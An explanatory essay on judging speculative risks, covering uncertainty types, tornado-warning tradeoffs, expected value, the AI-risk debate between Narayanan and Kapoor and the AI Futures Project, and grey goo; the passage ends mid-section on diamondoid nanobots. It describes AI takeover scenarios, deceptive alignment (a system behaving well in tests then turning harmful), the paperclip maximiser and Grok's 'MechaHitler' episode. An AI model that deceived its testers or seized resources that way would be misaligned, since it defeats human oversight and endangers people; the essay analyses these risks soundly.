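# Speculative risks: when to take them seriously, and how reasoning about them goes wrong

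## What a speculative risk is

A speculative risk is a harm that might happen, where nobody has settled whether the true chance of it is above zero. Usually this is because nothing like it has happened before and nobody can test for it directly. Physicists have had to answer the charge that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, and engineers the charge that tiny self-copying machines might consume it. Similar questions now hang over artificial intelligence and engineered organisms. People who must judge such claims cannot wait for the harm itself to decide the matter, and they cannot act on every frightening story either. (Insurers use the same phrase for something else, a venture that can bring a gain as well as a loss, such as buying shares.)

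When a driver applies for car insurance, the insurer estimates the risk from the accident records of similar drivers. It might start with drivers in the same city, then narrow to those of the same age with the same type of car. Such a set of past cases is called a reference class, and choosing one takes some judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that this choice might shift the estimate by 20% or so, which still leaves it accurate enough for an insurance company.

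Insurers have no records from which to estimate the chance that a future AI system, far more capable than people, will escape human control and cause human extinction. Analysts have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the most important questions, which are whether anyone can build such a system and whether people would lose control of it.

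They grant that the two cases differ only in degree. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 also looked unique, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could be classed with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. It is much harder to find a comparable class of events for extinction through AI.

People ordinarily call a risk speculative when it has no precedent, no agreed model and no direct test. A missing precedent alone does not make a risk speculative. Nobody has watched an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe strike the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how often impacts of a given energy occur. They use the model to extrapolate from small impacts to large ones, so they can estimate the risk without a past catastrophe to study.

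Researchers share no such model for catastrophe from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects). They found that the debate was fragmented and that bold claims often lacked support. Researchers also can't test a claim directly when doing so would require the catastrophe to happen.

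Sometimes people cannot even list all the possible harms. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where people know which events could occur but cannot assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, argues that the problem starts earlier, because nobody can list all the relevant events.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use the term more narrowly. They call a risk speculative when there is "epistemic uncertainty about whether or not the true risk is zero". Such uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more research or observation could remove it.

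Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a definite path that would either hit the Earth or miss it, so the true chance (if nobody intervened) was 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected the limits of the measurements, since a range of orbits fitted the observations so far and a small share of them ended in a collision. Further measurements soon ruled out a collision with the Earth, according to the European Space Agency's notice *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

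Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as a contrasting case. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly describing how unpredictably events unfold. A crisis may or may not escalate, and an officer may or may not misread a screen. More observation won't turn that 10% into 0% or 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this stochastic uncertainty, though the more usual name is aleatory uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of engineers who may know very well how often a detector gives a false alarm but still have no idea whether it will give one tonight.

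The distinction matters because two risks with the same probability can require different responses. If a 2% estimate reflects ignorance, it may be better to study the question before acting, provided there is time and the study does not cost too much. If it reflects chance, further study is less useful, and the money may do more good if spent on changing the odds or preparing for the event.

But the National Academies point out that a single decision typically involves both kinds of uncertainty. This includes decisions about nuclear war, since governments pay intelligence agencies to find out what possible attackers want and can do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, even calls their distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Research can also increase uncertainty, by revealing a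 source of doubt that nobody had recognised. So the claim that research could settle a risk is about what is possible in principle, not about when it might happen.

A risk can also fit the narrow meaning of "speculative" better than the ordinary one. The asteroid meets Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but it was easy to assess compared with other speculative risks, because asteroids have hit the Earth before, astronomers agree on how orbits work, and they could test the prediction by observing the asteroid again.

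Catastrophic misalignment means that an advanced AI acts against the intent of the people who built it or use it, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor rate this as by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may or may not hold for the systems people build. They expect research to give a better idea of whether the assumptions hold. It may, but researchers can't schedule an observation to find out, as astronomers can by booking another night at the telescope.

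### False alarms and missed warnings

Someone who judges a risk claim can go wrong in two ways.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People act on the warning** | Justified warning: precautions have something to prevent | False alarm: people pay for precautions they did not need |
| **People dismiss the warning** | Missed warning: the harm arrives and nobody has prepared | Correct dismissal: nothing happens and nobody has paid |

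Strictly, a false alarm is a warning about a harm that would not have happened even without precautions. If people take precautions after a warning and no harm follows, outside observers may be unable to tell for years whether the precautions worked or the alarm was false.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. American weather forecasters face this tradeoff every tornado season, and they track their results. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to show stronger warning signs than storms that do not, but the two groups overlap, so forecasters will misjudge a few storms wherever they set the threshold for a warning. If they demand more evidence before warning, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

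*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses 31 years of records to track the share of tornadoes that the National Weather Service warned of in advance. The share rose from about a quarter in 1986 to about 70% by 2011. It then dropped, and was roughly half from 2013 to 2016.

Neither the forecasters' skill nor the tornadoes had changed much. But after a run of disasters in the spring of 2011, including the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, there were calls for fewer false alarms. The data are consistent with the weather service responding by requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. (It also cut the default length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30, which Brooks and Correia treat as a lesser cause.) False alarms did fall. But in their model, around 2008 to 2011, when about three in four warnings were false, cutting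 that share by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two percentage points. The additional missed tornadoes were mostly weaker ones, so the tradeoff is less bad than it sounds.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, a later review for the US Commerce Department's inspector general. They report that the service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years after 2011 but missed its detection goal in all 12. They could not determine the cause, though they cite the raised bar as the explanation given in the academic literature. The US government's false-alarm goal allows up to 71% of warnings to be false, even though meteorologists understand this danger well.

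Forecasters can reduce both kinds of error by getting better evidence, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. In the early 1990s the two groups of storms became easier to tell apart, and Brooks and Correia think this was probably because the service was installing a new radar system.

With a speculative risk, real dangers and false alarms still look alike, but there is no record of how often past warnings were right. Nobody has three decades of hits and misses on human extinction, so nobody can measure how high the threshold for taking a warning seriously is now, or how many more false alarms or missed dangers would result from moving it.

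### Expected value

The threshold for taking a risk seriously should depend on how bad a false alarm would be and how bad it would be to miss a real danger. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated these harms, even for tornadoes. The standard way to weigh them is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a harm would cost £200 million and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is

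0.01 × £200 million + 0.99 × £0 = £2 million.

If a harm would cost £200 million and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is £2 million. By this measure, a £1 million precaution that removes the danger entirely is worth buying, even though 99 times in 100 nobody will have needed it. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to £200,000 and the same precaution is a waste of money. The break-even probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm, which is 0.5% in this case.

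So a low probability is not by itself a reason to ignore a risk. But the decision depends heavily on the probability, which for a speculative risk may be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the method for AI catastrophe partly for this reason, noting that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the calculation above, a factor of ten was enough to reverse the decision. They add that the effects of policies are so uncertain that nobody can be sure whether some of them would raise or lower the risk.

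### What "goofy" means

"Goofy" is an informal word with no standard definition among writers on risk. A workable definition is that reasoning about a risk is goofy when its detail or confidence goes beyond what can be checked.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe some speculations that forecasters gave as reasons in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. One was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that an AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth, which would be a reason to worry less. They see nothing wrong with this sort of speculation, and they are right, as long as everyone remembers that it is speculation. It becomes silly when someone gives the story a precise probability, or adds details about what the AI would do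 next, even though no observation could count for or against any of it. The comforting story about space is no better founded than the one about cooling. Flatly asserting that a risk is zero can be silly too.

A danger can be real even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Imagine villagers who believe that a dragon lives inside a mountain because the mountain smokes, and who can describe the dragon's colour and temper. A visitor who laughs at them is right about the dragon, but should still leave, because the mountain is a volcano. A bad argument for a danger is only weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist. The evidence is somewhat stronger if capable people have looked hard for a better argument and found none.

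Several writers on AI think that something like the visitor's mistake is common. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, reports that the argument for AI doom sounds like dystopian science fiction, and that many reasonable researchers he talks to therefore dismiss other risks as well. The risks he lists in *machines of ruthless efficiency* include some that are already here, such as students who rely on chatbots and so do not learn. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long blog post on AI risk, also describes the "sci-fi" elements in the usual scenarios as a common reason people do not take the risk seriously, and says they should take it seriously.

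Lovre, in *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, complains that arguments for AI extinction risk often assume far too much without admitting it. He does not conclude that the risk is unreal or even low. He worries that the eventual danger may not match the scenarios in these arguments, and may get less scrutiny because of them. All three give impressions from their own circles, and none has measured how many people reason this way.

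## What follows, and what does not, from calling a risk speculative

People sometimes call a risk speculative as though that settled what to do about it. Written out, the reasoning is short:

1. Nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero.
2. Therefore people may ignore it.

The conclusion also requires the premise that it is acceptable to treat an unknown risk as zero. Few people would accept this premise if they saw it written down. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge can carry a lorry does not let the lorry cross.

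Scott Alexander named the safe uncertainty fallacy in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Someone commits it by saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will be fine.

Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution (the "MR" of the title). Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the start foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that society should go ahead. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine.

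Cowen also argued that because it is easier to destroy than to create, it is easier to tell a story in which everything goes wrong than one in which everything hangs together. As a result, he said, people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. That is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of doom, but not a reason to be confident that things will go well, since we can't foresee good futures any better than bad ones. Alexander's summary is a little unkind, since Cowen does not say that everything will be fine. But Cowen does say that society should take the plunge, and that advice depends on some view of the odds.

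### Can uncertainty make a risk small?

Alexander argues against dismissing an uncertain risk just because nothing has yet killed off humanity. The case for dismissing it is that disasters on that scale are so rare that anyone who predicts one needs a strong argument, and nobody has one where everything is uncertain. In reply, he imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The fact that no starship has ever killed anyone would not be a good reason to feel safe.

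People can estimate the risk from AI by looking for the closest precedents. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander can also point to about a dozen times when a more intelligent species of early human replaced the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. The comparison with early humans is weak, since none of them built its successor and some evolved into the next species. But explaining why it is weak, and why inventions are a better guide, requires arguments about AI itself rather than an appeal to its uncertain future.

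Another argument is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might be long dead. If only one of 100 possible outcomes is fatal, its chance might seem to be 1%, but Alexander notes that he could get it below 0.5% by thinking up more stories.

If every outcome on a list is treated as equally likely, the probability of a disaster depends on how someone divides up the list. With 99 harmless outcomes and one in which aliens kill everyone, the chance of the fatal outcome is 1%. If someone replaces that outcome with 99 entries, one for each weapon the aliens might use, half of the 198 entries are fatal and the chance rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything about the aliens.

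People may treat a claim as false until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that doctors found no study on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people, and told the public there was no evidence that it could. Nobody had done the study, so there was no evidence against it either. People also say "no evidence" when researchers have looked hard for an effect and failed to find it, which is a much better reason to worry less. It is fair to assume that an untested cancer drug doesn't work, but only because past experience shows that most things don't cure cancer.

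Alexander then overreaches in the other direction. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he has made up. But suppose nobody knows what colour a bloxor is. By this rule "it is red", "it is blue" and "it is green" would each get 50%, and three possibilities that exclude one another cannot add up to 150%. So ignorance alone does not give anyone a number, whether zero or a half. (Alexander does not apply the rule to AI. His own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, which he says he reached after much thought, was 33%.)

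### Do Narayanan and Kapoor want to set speculative risks aside?

The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a similar mistake. It concedes that they make no explicit recommendation when they introduce the category of speculative risk, but reads them as suggesting that policymakers should not focus on such risks. It has two objections.

The first is that the category of speculative risk makes no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear war is not a speculative risk, but forecasters disagree widely about it too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Facts that nobody yet knows could be decisive for both nuclear risk and AI risk, such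 as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, or whether future AIs will behave like agents. Someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%.

Some of this argument misses Narayanan and Kapoor's point. They are asking what research could find out, whereas perfect foreknowledge would make even a roll of the dice certain, so the argument would abolish chance. Their definition also depends on doubt about whether the risk is zero. Forecasters can disagree about how likely nuclear war is without any of them thinking that the risk might be zero, since several countries have the weapons and one has used them. In this respect, nuclear war differs from AI. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this, granting that AI is the harder case but regarding the difference as one of degree.

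The paper makes a better point in an appendix. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to worry about other effects of AI, including the erosion of social trust. But nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen trust, and nobody has a precise model of how it would do either. By their definition, that risk looks speculative too. They could answer that past technologies have often disrupted societies, as in the Industrial Revolution. That is reasonable, but it relies on precedent, which their definition does not mention.

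The group's other objection is that dismissing speculative risks would be wrong even if the category made sense, because people who do so are very uncertain about a danger yet act as if they were certain of safety. This fairly describes the safe uncertainty fallacy, but it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor only if they recommend ignoring such risks.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call for action on the risk and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI and how it fails. They also want governments to consider how much evidence each policy would produce when comparing policies. They favour early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and rules requiring companies to report harmful incidents, all of which they expect to help however AI develops.

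But the AI Futures Project has a point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as inequality and mass surveillance are far more important than the catastrophic ones. The extra research they ask for is mostly on questions that matter if their own view of AI is right, such as how criminals and other attackers actually use it. They also cautiously recommend that governments promote competition, including through the release of AI models that anyone can download and run. They admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

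So they do rank catastrophic misalignment low, and they would accept somewhat more of that risk in return for protection against other harms, because they think drastic controls would concentrate power in a few hands and do serious damage if AI turned out to be normal. They may be wrong, but they are weighing one danger against another rather than treating one as zero.

Their later writing is consistent with this. In September 2025 they replied to the AI Futures Project in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay. They said the project's response mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer it point by point. They did not address the objection to the category of speculative risk, but they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong.

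Two months later they signed a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes extremely fast AI progress. In the statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agree that nobody has solved the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend, and that research on it deserves investment. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. The *AI as Normal Technology* side would be unlikely to sign this if they thought the risk could be ignored.

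In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that a government needs a stronger justification to restrict people because of harms that nobody has yet seen. They think the justification must be stronger still if the restriction falls on people who would not cause the harm themselves, or if the government bypasses the normal process of making law. The paper covers people who misuse AI, for instance for cyberattacks or biological weapons, not misalignment.

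One of their examples is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because it would help criminals hide their messages. Court rulings and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Criminals do use encryption, so the fear had some basis, but a great deal would have been lost if the restrictions had lasted. On this view, a government may be limited in what it can do to people because of a risk that is only speculative. That does not mean nobody should investigate the risk.

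### Growthers and base-raters

The AI Futures Project's main example of a disastrous dismissal is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, eight days before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, Tyler Cowen published a column about two schools of thought, which he called "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers saw cases rising quickly and expected this to continue. Base-raters accepted the figures but thought very bad outcomes were not so likely, even if they could not say exactly why. In their experience, the world does not usually change very quickly, and growth rates do not stay the same for long. Cowen noted in their favour that Philip Tetlock had often found this way of thinking more reliable than the supposed wisdom of experts.

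The two schools could agree on the facts and still expect very different things. Suppose a country has 100 cases (the numbers here are invented) and the total doubles every three days. In 30 days it doubles ten times and reaches 102,400. If people start staying at home and the total doubles only every ten days, it doubles three times in the same period and reaches 800. The base-raters were right that growth of this kind always slows down eventually.

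It did not slow down soon enough, and anyone who had relied on the base-raters missed a warning. Cowen had not relied on them. He wrote that he still didn't know which perspective was wiser, but that his concerns were rising. The AI Futures Project says, in its own words, that the base-raters thought the risk was too speculative to worry about. In the lines it quotes from Cowen, they make the milder claim that the worst outcomes are unlikely. Someone can believe that and still take precautions.

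COVID-19 was also much less speculative than most risks called speculative. There had been pandemics before, epidemiologists had models of how infections spread, and new case counts arrived every day. The AI Futures Project expects this objection and answers that people did not see it that way at the time, and that many insisted there was "no evidence" because the case for a pandemic still required assumptions. This is a good point about how people misuse such words, but the example still comes from a field with far better data than anyone has about advanced AI.

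COVID-19 is a counterexample to the claim that it's always safe to ignore a risk until its assumptions are proven. But one example can't show how often people are wrong to dismiss a risk. To find that out, somebody would have to collect cases in which some people raised an alarm and others called it unproven, without choosing the cases by how they ended, and count how many of the dismissals were wrong.

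The AI Futures Project chose COVID-19 as its example knowing how the pandemic had turned out. It considers whether this is unfair, since other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It thinks the choice is fair because it is only asking people to use their best tools for making decisions under uncertainty, instead of assuming that they are safe. COVID-19 is a good enough example for that request. It would be a poor argument for siding with growthers in general, and Tetlock's work, as Cowen reports it, is some evidence against doing so.

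### Science fiction and absurdity

People also dismiss risks because they sound like science fiction. Some predictions about AI do sound that way, and the *AI 2027* team's statement in Asterisk describes some of the things the team expects, such as superintelligence and nanofactories, as "sci-fi-sounding". But a danger's first appearance in a novel tells us little about it, because novelists have written about things that later happened and about things that never did. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895, which nobody has built, and about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one.

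A risk's resemblance to fiction can raise a fair doubt about why people believe in it. Novelists choose events for their drama, and a vivid film may make an outcome feel more likely than it is. People who suspect that their worry comes from a film should look for an argument that supports it and, if they find one, judge it on its merits. The same applies to people who feel sure that humanity will win because it usually does in films.

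When someone calls a risk absurd, they may mean that the idea contradicts itself, as the idea of a round square does. If it does, there is no need to look for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They argue that intelligence is not well defined across species and can't be measured on a single scale.

The AI Futures Project answers with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), which uses the same sort of argument to conclude that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, so it is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's further point that the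 danger depends on how much power an AI has to change the world, not on how intelligent it is.

More often "absurd" just means strange. A common target is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor look for the assumption they think is wrong, which is more useful than laughing at the idea. They argue that an organisation would not let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable at less important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at those. A robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

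Other people can check an objection in this form. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful, and points out that in 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". Grok had been instructed to avoid political correctness, and the group suggests that it took this too literally. A prediction of this would have sounded absurd too. The incident was embarrassing rather than catastrophic, but it is some evidence that companies don't always test their systems before releasing them to a large audience.

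Another version of the worry, which researchers call deceptive alignment, does not depend on careless companies. A system might behave well in tests and turn harmful once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard this as an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect advances in AI to make deception easier to detect as well as to carry out. People who dismiss the worry because the paperclip example is absurd miss this disagreement, which is the one that matters.

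### Distraction from present harms

The complaint that a speculative risk distracts people from present harms can be correct even if the risk is real. Critics who make this complaint argue that people have limited attention, and that talk of AI catastrophe draws it away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. They think the present harms deserve that attention more, and conclude that people should talk less about catastrophe.

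In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct and assess this argument and two other common ones against worrying about existential risk from AI. They note that critics had made such arguments widely in the press, but academics had rarely examined them rigorously. One step in the argument, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, is a factual claim that researchers can test.

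Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts people from immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe in any case.

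This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about others. It is weaker evidence about legislators, research funders and newspaper editors, because their time and money are limited. A committee that devotes its only hearing to extinction has no hearing left for biased hiring software, even if every member still worries about both.

Counts of researchers are more direct evidence on this, but they are rough. The AI Futures Project claims that papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also notes that in 2024 Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness. It estimates that about 125 people work on alignment across all companies, based on a 2022 projection of 500 alignment researchers worldwide by 2025, about a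 quarter of them at companies.

The group wants more work on misalignment, so it has a stake in these numbers. If they are even roughly right, worries about catastrophe had not crowded out work on present harms. But the numbers cannot show how many more people would have worked on present harms if nobody had talked about catastrophe.

Work on one danger can also help with another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against people who misuse AI, such as better cybersecurity, to also protect against misaligned AI, so spending on those defences distracts from neither problem. The complaint about distraction is more serious where policies conflict. For example, a government that restricts openly released models to prevent a catastrophe may leave more power with a few companies.

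### Good reasons to set a risk aside

People are sometimes right to set a speculative risk aside, but they need a better reason than the fact that it is speculative. One good reason is that there is no way for the harm to happen. In 1910 astronomers detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the tail of Halley's Comet, and some people were frightened because the Earth was about to pass through the tail. But the gas in a comet's tail is so thin that nobody could have breathed in a dangerous amount.

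This reason is stronger when people understand the thing they fear. Astronomers knew enough about comets to say that the gas could not hurt anyone. Nobody would know enough about Alexander's starship to rule out harm, so failing to think of a way it might kill people would be very weak evidence that it was safe.

A risk can also drop out of consideration when someone refutes a premise that the argument for it needs. The case for worrying about the asteroid 2024 YR4 required an orbit that would hit the Earth in 2032, and measurements have since excluded every such orbit. Refuting a premise removes only the risks whose arguments need it. If companies turned out to be very good at catching systems that take orders too literally, we could dismiss the paperclip maximiser but not deceptive alignment, which involves systems that pass the tests. Doubt about a premise is not enough to dismiss a risk.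 Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt the assumptions behind the paperclip story, but they do not claim to have refuted them.

Finally, even when everyone agrees that a risk is real, the same effort may do more good elsewhere. Suppose a council can spend £1 million either on reducing the chance of a £200 million disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth £200,000 on average, or on a flood barrier that prevents £3 million of expected damage. It should build the barrier. But if an engineer finds a way to get the same reduction in risk for £50,000, each pound spent on reducing that risk will prevent £4 of expected loss, against £3 for the barrier, and the council should pay for that first.

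## Separating one failed scenario from the general case

Most people first hear of a speculative risk through a scenario, a story about how the harm would happen. Behind the scenario there is usually a general case, the argument that this kind of harm is likely enough to matter, however it comes about. When an expert shows that a scenario would not work, sceptics tend to say the danger has gone, and people who believe in the danger tend to say the scenario was only an example. Who is right depends on how much the general case relied on that scenario.

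Four steps help to settle this:

1. Write down the general case without any scenario in it.
2. List the scenarios that people have offered for it.
3. Ask whether the argument depends on each scenario, or whether the scenario only illustrates it.
4. When a scenario fails, lower the probability of the harm according to how much depended on that scenario.

The general case is easiest to write down as a short list of premises. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, does this for existential risk from AI before she looks for holes in the argument. She gives three premises:

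- Superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals.
- Their goals would probably lead to a future about as bad, for people, as an empty universe.
- Systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from people.

She gives two ways the last premise could be true. AI might destroy humanity quickly, or it might gradually gather power and resources until people no longer had much say. Her outline doesn't mention any particular weapon or machine.

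The argument needs all three premises but only one of the two routes. If a critic shows that a premise is half as likely as people thought, the probability that the whole argument holds also halves. Halving the probability of one route lowers that probability by less, because the argument can still hold through the other route.

### How far to lower the probability

Suppose a ship has a 30% chance of sinking on its next voyage, and that a sinking would have exactly one of four causes, each accounting for part of that 30%. We can imagine 1,000 equally likely ways the voyage could go (the numbers are invented).

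| What happens | Share of the danger | Probability | Cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boilers explode | 0.4 | 0.12 | 120 |
| The ship hits a sandbar | 0.3 | 0.09 | 90 |
| A storm sinks it | 0.2 | 0.06 | 60 |
| It collides with something | 0.1 | 0.03 | 30 |
| It arrives safely | – | 0.70 | 700 |

An engineer now inspects the boilers and finds that they cannot explode. This rules out 120 of the cases. The ship sinks in 180 of the remaining 880, so the probability of sinking is now about 0.20. That is an improvement, but few people would board a ship with that chance of sinking.

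If other experts rule out the sandbar and the storm as well, 730 cases remain and the ship sinks in 30 of them. The probability is then about 0.04. In general, if the harm has probability *p* and the refuted route has share *s*, the new probability is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Now suppose the passengers' most discussed example of how the ship could sink is a collision with a whale, which accounts for only 0.02 of the sinkings, or 6 of the 1,000 cases. If a biologist rules out whales, 994 cases remain. The ship sinks in 294 of them, so the probability of sinking is still about 0.30.

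A failed scenario is some evidence against the general case. How much depends on the scenario's share of the total risk, so ruling out one with a large share can remove much of that risk. The share does not depend on how often or how vividly people describe the scenario.

(Discovering that the boilers are sound is slightly different from repairing them. If the crew had repaired boilers that would have exploded, the 120 cases would have become safe arrivals, and the probability would be 180/1,000, or 0.18. The engineer has not changed the ship. She has only shown that some of the cases were never going to happen.)

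Critics often show that a route is less likely than people thought, without ruling it out. If the engineer finds that an explosion is only a quarter as likely, 30 of the 120 cases remain. The ship then sinks in 210 of 910 cases, and the probability of sinking falls to about 0.23.

The calculation also assumes that the list of routes is complete, which is hard to justify when a risk has no precedent. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. Checking every cause of a larger blast on their list would not have revealed this one. So the list should include an entry for routes that nobody has thought of, with its own share.

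Evidence against one route can also weaken the case for another. If the engineer finds that the person who warned about the boilers misread the gauges, that person's warning about the sandbar also deserves less trust, so the probability should fall by more than the formula gives.

### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described the benefits and risks of building things atom by atom with tiny machines. He imagined artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen, copy themselves and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

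By 2004 Drexler thought grey goo was a distraction. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he explains the argument of *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix. Manufacturers would not need machines that copy themselves, because machines that don't are simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He wishes he had earlier described a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, which could not wander off any more than a printer could. *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), an article in Physics World, also describes visions of grey goo as "probably wide of the mark".

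This argument is about incentives, and Drexler himself says that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. It gives good reason to doubt that a company would accidentally lose control of replicators it built to make ordinary goods, but it does not apply to someone who wants to build a replicator as a weapon, because that person has an incentive.

How much less someone should worry depends on what they were worried about. If they feared that self-copying machines would destroy the biosphere by accident, little reason for that worry remains, because grey goo was nearly the whole of that risk. If they feared that advanced nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe, grey goo was one route among several, and the others remain. Drexler now thinks the chief danger is what people will choose to do with the technology while states and companies compete.

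He complains that newspapers confused the two claims. The Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying that there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that people might use it to make powerful weapons, a far more serious danger. A reader who had written down the general case first would have noticed that he could hold only one of these views.

The failure of the grey goo scenario is hardly any evidence that weapons are dangerous. In the ship example, ruling out the boilers raises the probability of hitting the sandbar only from 9% to about 10%. Someone who stops worrying about grey goo and becomes much more worried about weapons needs a separate reason for the increased worry about weapons.

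### Diamondoid nanobots

A similar scenario appears in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has suggested that it might do so with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines made of stiff, diamond-like material. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* quotes a version in which these machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and "strike on a timer". In an older version, the AI starts by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.

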